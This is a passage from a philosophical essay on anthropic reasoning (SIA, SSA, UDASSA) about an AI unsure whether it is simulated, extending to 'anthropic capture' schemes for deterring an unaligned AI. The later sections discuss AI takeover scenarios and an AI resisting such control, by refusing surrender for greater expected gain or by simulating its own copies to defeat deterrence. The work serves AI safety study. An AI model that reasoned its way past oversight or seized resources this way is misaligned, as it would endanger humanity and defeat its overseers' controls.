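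This reverses the result of the three-world example. The distant simulator's weight drops from 10,000 to 0.00002, and the tester, if it still runs its 1,000 copies separately, gets about 99% of the AI's credence. If the tester takes the same shortcut, the AI's credence that it is simulated falls to about 9%. So under SIA, a routine software shortcut can take the AI from near certainty that it is simulated to thinking it probably isn't. Narrow SSA also depends on the count, but less, and the shortcut would lower the AI's credence that it is simulated from about 10% to 5%.

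Runs can also be hard to count when they share hardware. Some safety-critical computers do every calculation on three processors and compare the results. It isn't obvious whether an AI on such a machine has one copy or three, or what happens if engineers gradually merge the three circuits into one. Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this kind of problem with him as an objection to SIA, and also doubted that counting observers would fit well with quantum mechanics. Carlsmith accepts the difficulties but answers that any view needs some way of counting observers, if only to say how many people are in a set of rooms. That is fair, though SIA depends on the count more than narrow SSA does.

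Counting moments, as Carlsmith does, gives a higher total than counting instances if a simulator keeps restarting the same instance from a saved state. The higher total seems right, for the same reason that Beauty should consider both of her possible wakings on tails. The choice of what to count also affects other arguments. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* claims that the doomsday argument becomes much sharper if you treat yourself as a random observation instead of a random observer.

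Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and weights each moment by the size of the mind that has it. Pereira needs this because animals greatly outnumber humans, so a human wouldn't be a typical observer if every mind counted equally. The weighting makes no difference if all the AI's copies run the same program, because their minds are the same size. But a simulator could save money by running a much smaller model that receives the same inputs and gives the same answers. If the smaller model has the same evidence, it counts as a full copy when the AI counts runs or moments, but only as a fraction of one under Pereira's weighting. A model a hundredth of the size might cost a hundredth as much to run, so the same money would buy a hundred times as many copies with roughly the same total weight.

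## The presumptuous philosopher objection

The best-known objection to SIA would remain even if an AI could count its copies perfectly, because it concerns how confident SIA makes people who have done no experiments. Bostrom's original story, which Bostrom and Ćirković quote in their reply to Olum, is set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. On both theories the universe is finite, but it contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true. Theoretical considerations favour neither theory, so the physicists prepare a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore already about a trillion times as likely to be true.

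Bostrom and Ćirković think this comes close to refuting SIA. The objection has four premises:

1. Leaving SIA aside, it is reasonable to consider T1 and T2 equally likely before the experiment.
2. The philosopher could be any of a trillion times as many observers if T2 is true.
3. Given 1 and 2, SIA makes T2 a trillion times as likely as T1.
4. Nobody should be that confident of T2 before the experiment.

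It follows that SIA is wrong. The third premise is just arithmetic, so a defender of SIA has to reject one of the others.

The substation AI can make the same sort of declaration. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to two theories about its simulators. On the sparse theory they run 1,000 copies of it, and on the crowded theory they run 10¹⁵, a trillion times as many. Each world also contains one unsimulated copy. If the AI uses SIA, it favors the crowded theory by about a trillion to one before checking a single reading. This is presumptuous because the AI claims to know how many copies its simulators run without having observed anything about them. Its belief that it is simulated is less of a problem, since even the sparse theory would make it 99.9% sure of that.

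### How much evidence would change the verdict?

Let k be the number of copies in the crowded world divided by the number in the sparse one. Suppose a test gives a result that is L times as probable if the sparse theory is true. By Bayes' rule, under SIA:

odds of the sparse theory = (sparse prior / crowded prior) × L/k

With equal priors, the sparse theory becomes more probable than the crowded theory only if L is greater than k, which is about a trillion for the AI. The AI would therefore need a result that favours the sparse theory by more than about a trillion to one to consider it more probable, and by about 99 trillion to one to be 99% confident of it.

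Bostrom and Ćirković illustrate this with a sequel set in 2200. Two new theories, T3 and T4, imply universes of the same size, but the density of observers is a trillion times as high if T4 is true. The physicists offer to pay the philosopher $1,000 if their experiment favours T4, provided he pays them $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts and loses. Although the experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, he still gives T3 a probability of only one in a million, and he accepts the same bet on a repeat. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that he is making a fool of himself.

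By the same arithmetic, a second loss would bring him to even odds, and a third would bring the odds to a million to one in favour of T3. So someone who accepts SIA can still be persuaded by evidence, provided that the tests err independently. The last column of the table shows what happens if there is also a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw that would make every test favour T3 regardless of the truth.

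| Tests favouring T3 | Credence in T3, independent errors | Credence in T3, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,999 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

Repeating the experiment can't rule out a flaw that all the repeats share, so the philosopher never gets beyond one in a thousand.

Carlsmith thinks it is a little unfair to imagine the philosopher losing. If SIA is right, the first test had only about a one-in-a-million chance of favouring T3, so the story is like one in which somebody bets against Bob winning the lottery and loses twice. This complaint is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects SIA, because they think the first test had an even chance of favouring T3 and the philosopher should have known it.

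### Tests with simulated instruments

The AI could try to test the sparse theory by consulting a register of all the world's computing hardware. Suppose the register lists enough hardware for only 1,000 copies. If the AI is unsimulated and the register is accurate, this is good evidence for the sparse theory. But a simulated copy sees whatever register its simulator provides. If the crowded theory is true and one in a million simulated copies sees such a register, a billion copies see one. If the sparse theory is true, at most 1,001 do. SIA still favours the crowded theory by about a million to one.

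The register can reverse SIA's conclusion only if fewer than about one in a trillion of the simulated copies in the crowded world would see the low figure, so the AI would have to be almost certain that its simulators don't falsify registers. If it thinks there is even a 1% chance that they show the low figure to half of their copies, then on average 0.5% of the copies see it. Seeing the low figure then favours the sparse theory by at most 200 to one, which still leaves odds of about five billion to one against that theory. Checking the register against electricity bills or chip sales won't help much, because a simulator who falsifies one can falsify them all. Falsification by the simulator is the shared flaw in the table, and it is much more likely here than one in a billion.

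*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) gives a reason for ignoring simulators in a different case. It uses the philosopher's reasoning to argue that life spreads between star systems, since a galaxy where it does could have ten billion inhabited planets instead of one. Simulators have no obvious reason to prefer either answer, so they wouldn't all lie about it in the same way. This could reassure an AI checking an incidental fact, such as the flicker in the voltage. It is less reassuring about the amount of computing power in the world, because simulators may well want to mislead their copies about that.

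The AI could get some evidence without instruments, by working out how many operations its own program needs. If nobody has tampered with its reasoning, the answer is the same in a simulation. The AI would then know how much computation each copy requires, but not how much its simulators have available.

Or the AI could look for evidence that it is unsimulated. If it were sure of that, SIA would return the two theories to their equal priors, because each world has one unsimulated copy. But the evidence would have to be extraordinarily strong. The crowded theory is still twice as probable as the sparse one if one simulated copy in 10¹⁵ would see the same evidence, and about a billion times as probable if one in a million would.

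### Olum's defence and the reply

Olum favors SIA mainly because it cancels the doomsday argument. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, he supports SIA by comparing two experiments. In both, a coin toss decides whether an experimenter puts ten people or a thousand into numbered rooms. In the first, she chooses them at random from a very large pool. If you are chosen, you should be 99% confident that there are a thousand, because you were a hundred times as likely to be chosen for a group of a thousand as for a group of ten. In the second, she has already decided to include you however the coin lands, so your being there is no evidence of how it landed.

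Olum thinks that existing is like being chosen in the first experiment. Everyone in the first experiment can reason in the same way, but in the second you were guaranteed a place and most people in the larger group weren't. This argument is particularly strong for an AI with exact copies, because each of the 10¹⁵ copies would have to believe that it alone was guaranteed a place. But narrow SSA treats the AI's existence in a third way, in which someone with this evidence was guaranteed to exist but it didn't have to be this particular AI. Olum's symmetry argument doesn't rule this out.

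Some dispute that SIA defeats the doomsday argument. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, reformulates the argument by averaging over the ways observers could be distributed in space. In this version, favoring a larger total number of observers doesn't change how many you should expect in your own population. Simpson estimates a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year under both self-sampling and SIA. If this is right, the fact that SIA cancels the original argument is a weaker reason to accept SIA. Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, had already concluded that anyone who wants to reject the doomsday argument needs grounds other than SIA.

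Olum accepts the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion if the two theories start out equally likely. But he suggests that they may not, because a theory may be less likely in proportion to the size of the universe it implies. His analogy resembles Pascal's mugging. If you refuse to give a stranger a dollar today for a promised $10 tomorrow, you presumably think the chance of being paid is below 10%. If you still refuse when he promises $10 million, you must now think the chance is below one in ten million.

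Bostrom and Ćirković answer that nothing justifies such a prior. Scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, but they don't generally object to large amounts of matter, and many cosmologists think that the universe is infinite. In the story, the physicists also have good theoretical reasons to treat T1 and T2 as equals. And the proposal doesn't help in the sequel, because T3 and T4 imply universes of the same size.

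Olum could penalise theories for their number of observers instead of their size. If he divides each theory's prior by that number and SIA then multiplies by it, the two cancel, and SIA no longer gives the philosopher a reason to favour the theory with more observers. But the reason for adopting SIA was that it cancels the doomsday argument, and with this penalty it no longer does.

The AI faces the same choice. A penalty on the size of the universe wouldn't favor either of its two theories, because simulators could run a quadrillion copies in the same space as a thousand. A penalty on the number of copies would divide a theory's prior p by its number of copies N, and SIA would multiply the result by N, which restores p, the weight that narrow SSA gives. The AI would then also have narrow SSA's excessive confidence about coins that nobody has tossed. A milder penalty is reasonable if the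 AI doubts the larger number because running so many copies would take a lot of computing power, but that penalty depends on what the AI knows about computing power, and there is no reason for it to match the number of copies.

### Is SSA any less presumptuous?

In Carlsmith's variant of the case, both T1 and T2 put Earth at the exact centre of a sphere full of inhabited planets, but the sphere in T2 holds a trillion times as many observers. Everyone elsewhere can tell that they aren't at the centre, so you, on Earth, can't be one of the extra observers, and premise 2 of the objection is false. SIA leaves the theories equally likely, and you should do the experiment. But if the reference class includes all observers, SSA makes T1 a trillion times as likely as T2, because people on Earth are a much larger share of everyone in the smaller sphere. A philosopher who accepts SSA with that reference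 class would be as confident in the smaller universe as the original philosopher was in the larger one.

The threshold for evidence is also the same, except that the ratio of class sizes replaces the ratio of copies. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein 2024) describes archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of people just like us lived in prehistoric times. A philosopher replies that the data must be wrong, because if it were right, we would be very unlikely to have been born so late. If the class would otherwise contain 100 billion humans, an extra quadrillion makes it about 10,000 times larger. Someone who uses SSA with this class and considers both possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore disbelieve the archaeologists unless their evidence favors the larger population by more than 10,000 to one.

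Grace (2011), in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher*, concludes that presumptuousness can't count in favour of SSA, because supporters of either rule end up ridiculously certain in some case. Grace adds that people usually treat the presumptuous philosopher as the big argument against SIA alone, so they should move somewhat towards SIA once they notice that SSA has the same problem. This is a fair response to anyone who rejected SIA for being presumptuous and then adopted SSA with a wide reference class.

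The objection is weaker against narrow SSA, which favors neither the crowded theory nor its rival. An AI that uses narrow SSA has a credence of 1/2 in the crowded theory, and a test with a one-in-a-million error rate then settles which theory is true. But this assumes that the AI updates its pre-test credences in the usual way. If it instead applies narrow SSA afresh to all its evidence, including the test result, it learns nothing from the test, because some of the 10¹⁵ copies in the crowded world are certain to see a misleading result. This is Bostrom's reason for rejecting narrow SSA.

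### Accepting the verdict

Carlsmith agrees that the presumptuous philosopher is a very bad result for SIA. But he thinks we should consider accepting it, because SSA is about as presumptuous in cosmology and has stranger consequences elsewhere, such as near certainty about how a coin will land before it is tossed.

He softens the result by pointing out that nobody should be completely sure of SIA. If you have 90% credence in SIA and 10% in SSA, and the evidence comes to favour T1, he says that a simple way of combining the two rules might give you a credence of 10% in T1, far more than one in a trillion. Adelstein makes the same point.

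Combining the rules could change your mind even faster. Suppose you give SIA 90% and narrow SSA 10%, and a test with a one-in-a-million error rate favours T1. The probability of that result was about one in a million under SIA and about one in two under narrow SSA. If you treat the rules as competing hypotheses and update on the result, your credence in SIA falls to about one in 50,000, and you become almost certain of T1. It isn't clear that this update is justified, because the rules are about which credences are reasonable, not about a process in the world that an experiment could detect. Carlsmith leaves open how to combine them. This reply makes a cautious person less presumptuous only by supposing that SIA may be wrong, so it doesn't defend SIA itself.

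Adelstein goes further and doesn't find the philosopher's conclusion particularly counterintuitive. He asks you to imagine that you hatched from one of a googolplex of eggs, a number too large to write out in full, and that either every egg hatches into a person or only a few million do. In one version, everyone had a few seconds inside their egg to think about this before any hatched. If you remember thinking that your egg would probably hatch only if they all did, hatching is obviously strong evidence that they all did. Adelstein argues that those few seconds can't matter, so hatching is equally strong evidence for someone who never had them. He sees no important difference between this person and the presumptuous philosopher.

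For the AI, this resembles the case in which the laboratory starts every instance and then stops most of them after a second, so ordinary updating leads to SIA's answer. Opponents of SIA can accept this and still insist that the initial second matters, because it guaranteed that the AI would exist either way. The eggs in Adelstein's example provide the same guarantee, since there is one for you whichever hypothesis is true. Bostrom's story doesn't mention a stock of possible people waiting to exist. To apply the egg example to the philosopher's case, you have to reason as if there were one, which is more or less what people who reject SIA refuse to do.

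Adelstein also argues that every alternative to SIA has worse results. In the main argument, Adam doesn't yet know that he is the first human. He rejects SIA and considers two hypotheses equally likely: that the first human has no descendants, and that there are 10 billion people in total.

1. Since Adam rejects SIA, his existence doesn't favour the larger population.
2. If there are 10 billion people, he has a one-in-10-billion chance of being the first. If there is only one, he is certain to be the first.
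3. A voice from heaven tells him that he is the first. By ordinary updating, the smaller population is now 10 billion times as likely as the larger one.

Now suppose God will give Adam billions of descendants unless twenty fair coins all land heads. Under SSA, Adam should confidently expect twenty heads, as with the wounded deer. Under SIA, the larger population started out 10 billion times as likely, so what the voice tells him only returns him to the ordinary odds of the coin tosses.

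Someone could try to avoid this conclusion by denying that the voice tells Adam anything about the size of the population. Adelstein answers that this breaks a basic rule of probability, which is that you can't expect evidence to raise your credence on average. Adam would become certain of the larger population if he learned that he wasn't the first, so if learning that he is the first changes nothing, his credence in the larger population can rise but never fall.

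This is a strong argument against anyone who lets Adam divide his credence among all the people he might be and then update normally. It doesn't quite apply to every alternative to SIA. Bostrom lets the reference class change when Adam learns who he is, and double halfers also give up ordinary updating in cases like this, but both moves have drawbacks. Lewis's followers can accept the odd predictions about coins, and Schwarz's 2025 defence of Lewis's view shows that some people are still willing to. So Adelstein shows that the alternatives have drawbacks, which is good support for SIA but doesn't make the philosopher's trillion-to-one confidence any less strange.

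SIA can also make it rational to be confident that something very unlikely happened in the past. If a run of royal flushes in a poker game a century ago would have led to vastly more people, SIA may imply that the run happened. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because of the evidence it left behind. The comparison only partly helps, because Caesar left written records, whereas the only evidence for the royal flushes is that you exist.

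The philosopher's reasoning has practical consequences in astronomy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues that SIA favours a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the lack of any sign of aliens. Supporters of SIA would then need something that suppresses observers, and the paper takes this as tacit support for its own theory of destructive infections. If SIA counts only observers with our evidence, there is no direct conflict, because that evidence includes an empty sky. But SIA would still favour a mechanism that lets many civilisations reach our stage and stops them all from becoming visible, so it may still give the paper's theory some support.

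Brewer and colleagues consider the presumptuous philosopher a problem for SIA when people use it on its own. They also reject Neal's method, which uses only the probability that someone has exactly your memories, because it leads to similar conclusions about alien life that they consider inappropriate. This suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to SIA. Neal's method doesn't directly favor worlds with more observers, but someone is more likely to have your exact memories in such a world. Anyone who wants to avoid the philosopher's conclusion may also have to explain why some of those memories shouldn't count as evidence.

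### Is the AI's version easier to accept?

The AI's argument is stronger than the philosopher's in one respect. Its copies have exactly its evidence by definition, so premise 2 is secure. Bostrom's story doesn't establish that the philosopher could be any of the trillion trillion trillion observers, and most of them might know things about themselves that he knows to be false of himself. The AI's copies can also be real processes that a laboratory starts and counts. If many laboratories toss a coin to choose between running a thousand copies and a quadrillion, nearly all the resulting AIs will be right to bet on the larger number. We have no such series of trials for the universe, although Turchin argues that a large enough multiverse would provide one, because it would contain both crowded and sparse regions. SSA would then favour being in a crowded region, as SIA does.

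SIA's answer in the laboratory case is also less of a prediction than it looks. Suppose the laboratory tosses its coin tonight and runs the simulated copies afterwards. Under SIA, an AI that doesn't know whether it is one of the copies will be almost certain that the coin selected a quadrillion of them, because it is almost certain that the toss is already over. If it supposes that it is the unsimulated AI and the toss is still to come, its credence that the coin will select a quadrillion copies returns to 1/2.

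The AI's version is harder to accept when no laboratory has told it how the number of copies was chosen. The physicists in 2100 have a good deal of evidence for their two theories and lack only a reason to prefer one of them. An AI guessing at the resources of an unknown simulator has no comparable evidence, so premise 1 is much weaker. It could reasonably give the crowded theory a far lower prior than the sparse one, but with k at a trillion, that prior would have to be more than a trillion times lower for SIA to favor the sparse theory.

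The AI's estimate of k also comes from evidence that may be simulated. In the crowded world, nearly every copy that reads about its simulators' budget is reading something those simulators wrote. McQueen and Müller discuss a similar problem about Boltzmann brains, which are hypothetical observers that form by chance from random matter, with false memories. If a physical theory implies that most observers like you are Boltzmann brains, you should conclude that you are probably one. But then you have no reason to trust the observations that led you to the theory. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability, and one response is to reject any theory that leads to it.

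An AI could reject the crowded theory for the same reason, but a simulator can give every copy an accurate log, whereas a Boltzmann brain's memories match the world only by luck. The crowded theory therefore undermines itself only to the extent that the simulators are likely to be deceptive. The strength of this argument, like that of Birch's objection, depends largely on whether the AI has good reason to trust the log.

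Distrusting the evidence doesn't necessarily make an AI that uses SIA more modest, either. Suppose the AI reads a document stating that the simulators can run only 1,000 copies, and it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the document is a forgery by simulators who run 10¹⁵ copies and show it to all of them. The forgery has a weight of 1/1000 × 10¹⁵, or a trillion, and the honest document has a weight of about 1,000, so under SIA the odds are about a billion to one that the document is forged. The AI then rejects evidence it already has, which goes further than the philosopher in 2100, who only advised the physicists to skip an experiment.

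## Simulations run in order to influence an AI

A simulator might run copies of an AI purely to make the AI think that it is probably simulated. An AI that thinks so has a reason to do whatever its simulator would reward. The unsimulated AI has the same evidence as its simulated copies, so it has the same reason.

In a 2007 mailing list post, Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations to deter a dangerous AI. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places is about to turn the whole Earth into computers, which would kill everyone. Years in advance, Nelson would publicly promise that if people build a friendly AI first, he will ask it to recreate the dangerous one with the same goals and observations. If the recreated AI tries to destroy humanity, he will switch it off. If it backs down, he will let it finish its calculation. A dangerous AI that has read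 the promise can't tell whether it is the original. Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) notes the similarity to Elga's Dr. Evil case, in which Dr. Evil's enemies threaten to torture his duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

Bostrom called the effect "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists it among the ways of limiting what an AI can do, alongside boxing and tripwires. Bostrom says a mature civilisation could simulate an early AI using few of its resources, since an early AI uses only a small part of one planet's resources. He expects the effect to depend on the AI's goals. An AI that wants forty-five virtual paperclips could get everything it wants from a simulator, but one that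 wants as many paperclips as possible may care much more about the case where it is not simulated and could turn a universe into paperclips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a more hostile version, "probable environment hacking", in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Suppose the substation AI wants to do whatever its operator really wants. If it becomes nearly certain that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, it may conclude that the cause of its instructions, and so its real operator, is that superintelligence. The simulator then doesn't have to offer a reward. Yudkowsky expects this to work by default under three conditions:

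1. The AI reasons about what causes its inputs.
2. It thinks that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in our part of the universe and use logical decision theories, which tell an agent to take into account that others may predict its choice by reasoning about it.
3. Its goals refer to something that its beliefs about its surroundings can change, such as who the operator is.

The second condition is there because the superintelligence is too far away to send a message. It can influence the AI only if the AI works out for itself what the superintelligence would do.

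Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a specific offer with the same aim as Nelson's. If humanity builds an AI that shares its values and then settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build a dangerous AI. Each simulated AI that takes over but leaves humans free on Earth gets 10 real planets. An AI that harms humans gets at most a server to run on. To qualify for the planets, an AI must change its own code so that it will never harm humans, before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is simulated. Trying to find out first also disqualifies it.

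### What another copy is worth

Let q be the AI's prior that someone runs S simulated copies to influence it, and suppose there is one unsimulated copy in any case. The earlier formulas then become:

- credence in being simulated (narrow SSA) = q × S/(S + 1)
- odds of being simulated (SIA) = q × S to 1

With q at 0.01, the results are:

| Simulated copies | Credence under narrow SSA | Credence under SIA |
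|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

(In Nelson's and Matolcsi's stories, the worlds with simulations may contain no unsimulated copy, because humans there built a friendly AI. This hardly changes the figures once there are many copies.)

Narrow SSA's cap is q here, so a simulator gains almost nothing after the first hundred copies if the AI uses narrow SSA. The simulator would do better to raise q by making its promise more believable. Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to provide evidence that would do this. Under SIA, doubling the number of copies helps the simulator as much as doubling q.

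Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, suggests influencing an AI's belief that it is simulated without running any copies of it. He would give AIs a worldview in which our universe is a simulation that its creator keeps running only because humanity produces useful training data. An AI that harmed humanity would then risk ending the simulation and itself. He presents this as a hypothesis to test and accepts that the AIs with the worst goals may be the least receptive. He also notes that believing you are simulated doesn't by itself make you kinder, because the effect depends on what you think the simulation is for.

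Raising the AI's credence that it is simulated isn't enough if the reward is too small. Suppose Matolcsi's simulators have 1,000 planets to give away, the AI values every planet equally, and an unsimulated AI would lose one planet by sparing humanity. The simulators could run 100 copies and offer each 10 planets, or run one copy and offer it all 1,000.

| Plan | Expected gain and loss, narrow SSA | Expected gain and loss, SIA |
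|---|---|---|
| 100 copies, 10 planets each | 0.099 and 0.99 | 5 and 0.5 |
| 1 copy, 1,000 planets | 5 and 0.995 | 9.9 and 0.99 |

Under SIA, the gain is ten times the loss in both plans, because dividing a fixed total reward among more copies raises the AI's credence that it is simulated and shrinks its reward in the same proportion. So running more copies doesn't make even an AI that uses SIA easier to influence if the total reward is fixed and the AI always wants more planets. Under narrow SSA, the AI refuses the first plan and accepts the second.

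Extra copies do help against an AI that is easy to satisfy. Suppose that if Nelson's calculating AI attacks, it is certain to finish its calculation if it is unsimulated and certain to fail if it is simulated. If it behaves well, it has a 90% chance of finishing in either case. It should then behave well if its credence that it is simulated is above 0.1. With q at 0.01, SIA raises that credence above 0.1 with 12 copies, while narrow SSA keeps it below 0.1 however many copies there are. A simulator who only needs each copy to finish a calculation can probably run 12.

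The AI can't see how many copies exist, so S is the number it expects. Yudkowsky notes that a distant superintelligence would prefer to make the AI expect a million copies without running any. But an AI that predicts the superintelligence well enough would know if it didn't intend to run them, and in that case he expects the superintelligence to run them.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether the belief is a mistake

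Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this in the comments on Arbital. Christiano says that if beliefs about simulations cause only a few errors, engineers can correct them and limit the damage, although the same error could occur in every prediction system at once and last until a human steps in. If the AI is 99.999% sure that it is simulated, it could make tens of thousands of errors, which Christiano would call a failure of learning. A good learner should notice the pattern after predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation and being wrong each time.

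Christiano thinks that using a uniform prior over observers, as the indifference rule does, is a "critical learning failure". He compares it with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable way of predicting its inputs and gives simpler ones more weight. Some fairly simple predictors reject the simulation argument, so AIXI gives them some weight. Suppose one of them starts at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 against a rival that gives a 99.999% chance that the simulation will reveal itself at the next decision. Each time nothing unusual happens, the odds shift by a factor of 100,000 towards the predictor that rejects the simulation argument. After one ordinary outcome the odds are 1 to 10, and after two they are 10,000 to 1 in its favour. Christiano expects some limit on AIXI's confidence that it is simulated, though he doesn't claim to know whether AIXI would give that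 50% or 99.999%.

Yudkowsky questions whether the AI's belief that it is simulated is an error. If the AI can be manipulated only when it correctly predicts millions of simulations, a distant superintelligence has a reason to run them, and simulating an early AI takes very little compute. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then not remove this one. Christiano replies, in effect, that calling such a belief true or false requires too many philosophical assumptions.

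The simulator can also get around the learning argument by starting a new set of copies at each decision and giving them the unsimulated AI's memories, including those of earlier decisions at which nothing unusual happened. Even a hundred remembered false alarms would then not help an AI tell whether it is simulated, because the simulated copies would remember them too. An AI using SIA would start again from odds of q × S at each decision. The unsimulated AI would be wrong every time, although most of the AIs with its memories would be right.

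So Christiano and Yudkowsky partly disagree about whose predictions matter. Engineers who need the real breakers to work care about the unsimulated AI's predictions, and Christiano's learner serves them better. That is a good reason to build an AI that way, but a weaker reason to think its credence is correct, because a simulated copy that learned the same lesson would be wrong.

Yudkowsky's own precaution, described in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, is to design early AIs so that they don't think about aliens at all, since no known task requires it. He acknowledges that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally consider them, for example when explaining why the sky looks empty. Christiano thinks it is pretty futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering something humans can imagine. Yudkowsky also suggests an override that works through a direct input, such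 as a physical switch. A distant superintelligence can change what the AI believes about its operator, but it can't stop a real operator from pressing the switch.

### Weighting copies by simplicity

People who dislike counting copies can weight them by how easy they are to specify. The best-known version is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution and absolute self-selection assumption". It gives each computer program that outputs an observer's exact evidence a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. Such a program can have two parts, one that computes a world and one that works like an address, locating the observer in that world.

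Suppose that q already reflects how simple each world is, and that the address of a simulated copy is d bits longer than the address of the unsimulated one. Then:

odds of being simulated (UDASSA) = q × S × 2⁻ᵈ to 1

With a million copies and q = 0.01 again, the credence is 0.9999 if d is 0, as under SIA. Ten extra bits lower it to about 0.91, and 20 lower it to about 0.009.

Whether more copies help therefore depends on where the simulator puts them. If it keeps them all in one data centre that is as easy to locate as the real substation, each copy's address must also include its number, which takes about 20 bits for a million copies. The million copies together then have about as much weight as one, so the credence is about 0.01, roughly the limit under narrow SSA. If the simulator instead scatters the copies around the universe, each in a place as easy to specify as the substation, their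 addresses need no extra bits and a million copies have a million times the weight of one. A simulator could also try to put one copy somewhere unusually easy to describe. If that copy's address were ten bits shorter than the substation's, it would have the weight of 1,024 ordinary copies.

Simulators have to choose which AI to simulate, but this is a reason for d to be large only if they choose badly. If there are 2ᴺ equally plausible AIs, specifying this one takes N more bits. History also had to produce this AI instead of all the others, which is just as surprising, so the two penalties cancel if the simulators choose each AI roughly as often as history produces it. If they mostly simulate AIs that never arise anywhere, the full penalty applies only to the simulated case.

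UDASSA has a clear advantage over SIA because its total weight stays finite even if there are infinitely many copies. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, provided that no complete program is the beginning of another. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Two reasonable languages could easily differ by 20 bits in the length of the program that locates a simulated copy, and in the example above that would change the probability of being simulated from near certainty to less than 1%. So UDASSA replaces the problem of counting copies with the problem of choosing a language, which may be just as hard.

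### The sceptics

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (So8res) says it is a common confusion to think that agents using logical decision theories would be friendly to one another. Matolcsi replies to several of his arguments. Soares argues that people with current technology can't fool a superintelligence, and Matolcsi agrees but says that their distant descendants could. Soares also argues that you can't get half the universe from an AI while offering its simulated copies less than half a universe. Matolcsi accepts this too, so he asks the AI for one planet and offers its simulated copies ten.

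Their main disagreement is about q. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and Soares suspects that humanity will either succeed in nearly all the branches that start from now or fail in nearly all of them. If success requires 75 quantum events to each go the right way at even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds, by weight. The surviving branches would then struggle to get one star for the rest in return, even if they offered everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to have had the same idea.

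He adds that if success was unlikely, the survivors can run more simulations to compensate. This works under SIA. Under narrow SSA, whether it works depends on what the low probability means. If there is only one history and the AI is unsure how it went, the cap of q still applies. But if all the branches exist, they belong to one world, and SSA and SIA agree within a world. If 1% of branches succeed and each of those runs a million simulations, there would be about 10,000 simulated copies for every unsimulated one across all the branches, provided that branches of equal weight count equally. So someone who accepts many worlds can make Matolcsi's argument without SIA.

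Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader case in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They respond to AI researchers who propose training an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. They expect a superintelligence to recognize the real world, because it contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI and has simple physical laws that explain how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion intelligent trades might follow within a day, which its operators couldn't fake.

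This is convincing for a present-day laboratory but less so for a civilisation that has settled galaxies, which may be able to fake the trades. Matolcsi adds that such simulators could tamper with the AI's reasoning, which would make even its estimate of q unreliable.

For these more powerful simulators, *If Anyone Builds It* objects instead that the AI has no particular reason to think they care how it treats humans. Some alien might just as well be upset if the AI *doesn't* kill them. This objection works even if the AI is 99.99% sure that it is simulated, because it still wouldn't know what its simulators want. Matolcsi answers that descendants of a species like ours are the most obvious candidates for simulating Earth at this moment, and that some humans have already said in public what they would reward. This seems a good reason to put them ahead of a randomly imagined alien. But an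 AI that uses SIA ranks simulators by prior times number of copies, so it would also need to believe that nobody with the opposite wishes runs vastly more copies.

One rival simulator could be the AI itself. Nelson lists an AI's decision to create many simulated copies of itself among the things that could make it impossible to deter, and Matolcsi raises a similar possibility. Suppose the AI plans to conquer the universe, simulate its younger self 10,000 times and reward every copy that attacks. If humanity's descendants run only 100 copies with a prior of 0.01, the AI is far more likely under both rules to be in one of its own simulations. An AI that only wants more planets would gain nothing from this plan, because the rewards would come out of its own conquests. The plan might work for an AI that mainly wants to survive, and Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know how to reason about it.

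Nelson's list also includes AIs that act before they think of simulations, that are built to believe their world is real, or that refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate them. He thought the chance of success was small but high enough to make the attempt worth considering.

### Acting on the credence

An AI can be nearly certain that it is simulated and still behave as if it weren't. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9999 to being simulated, and the simulators will give it 10 planets if it surrenders completely. If it isn't simulated and refuses, it gets 10²⁰ planets. Surrendering gets it about 10 planets on average and refusing gets it 0.0001 × 10²⁰ = 10¹⁶, so it refuses. Bostrom makes this point about AIs that always want more. Matolcsi's offer avoids the problem because sparing the Earth doesn't require the AI to give up the rest of the universe.

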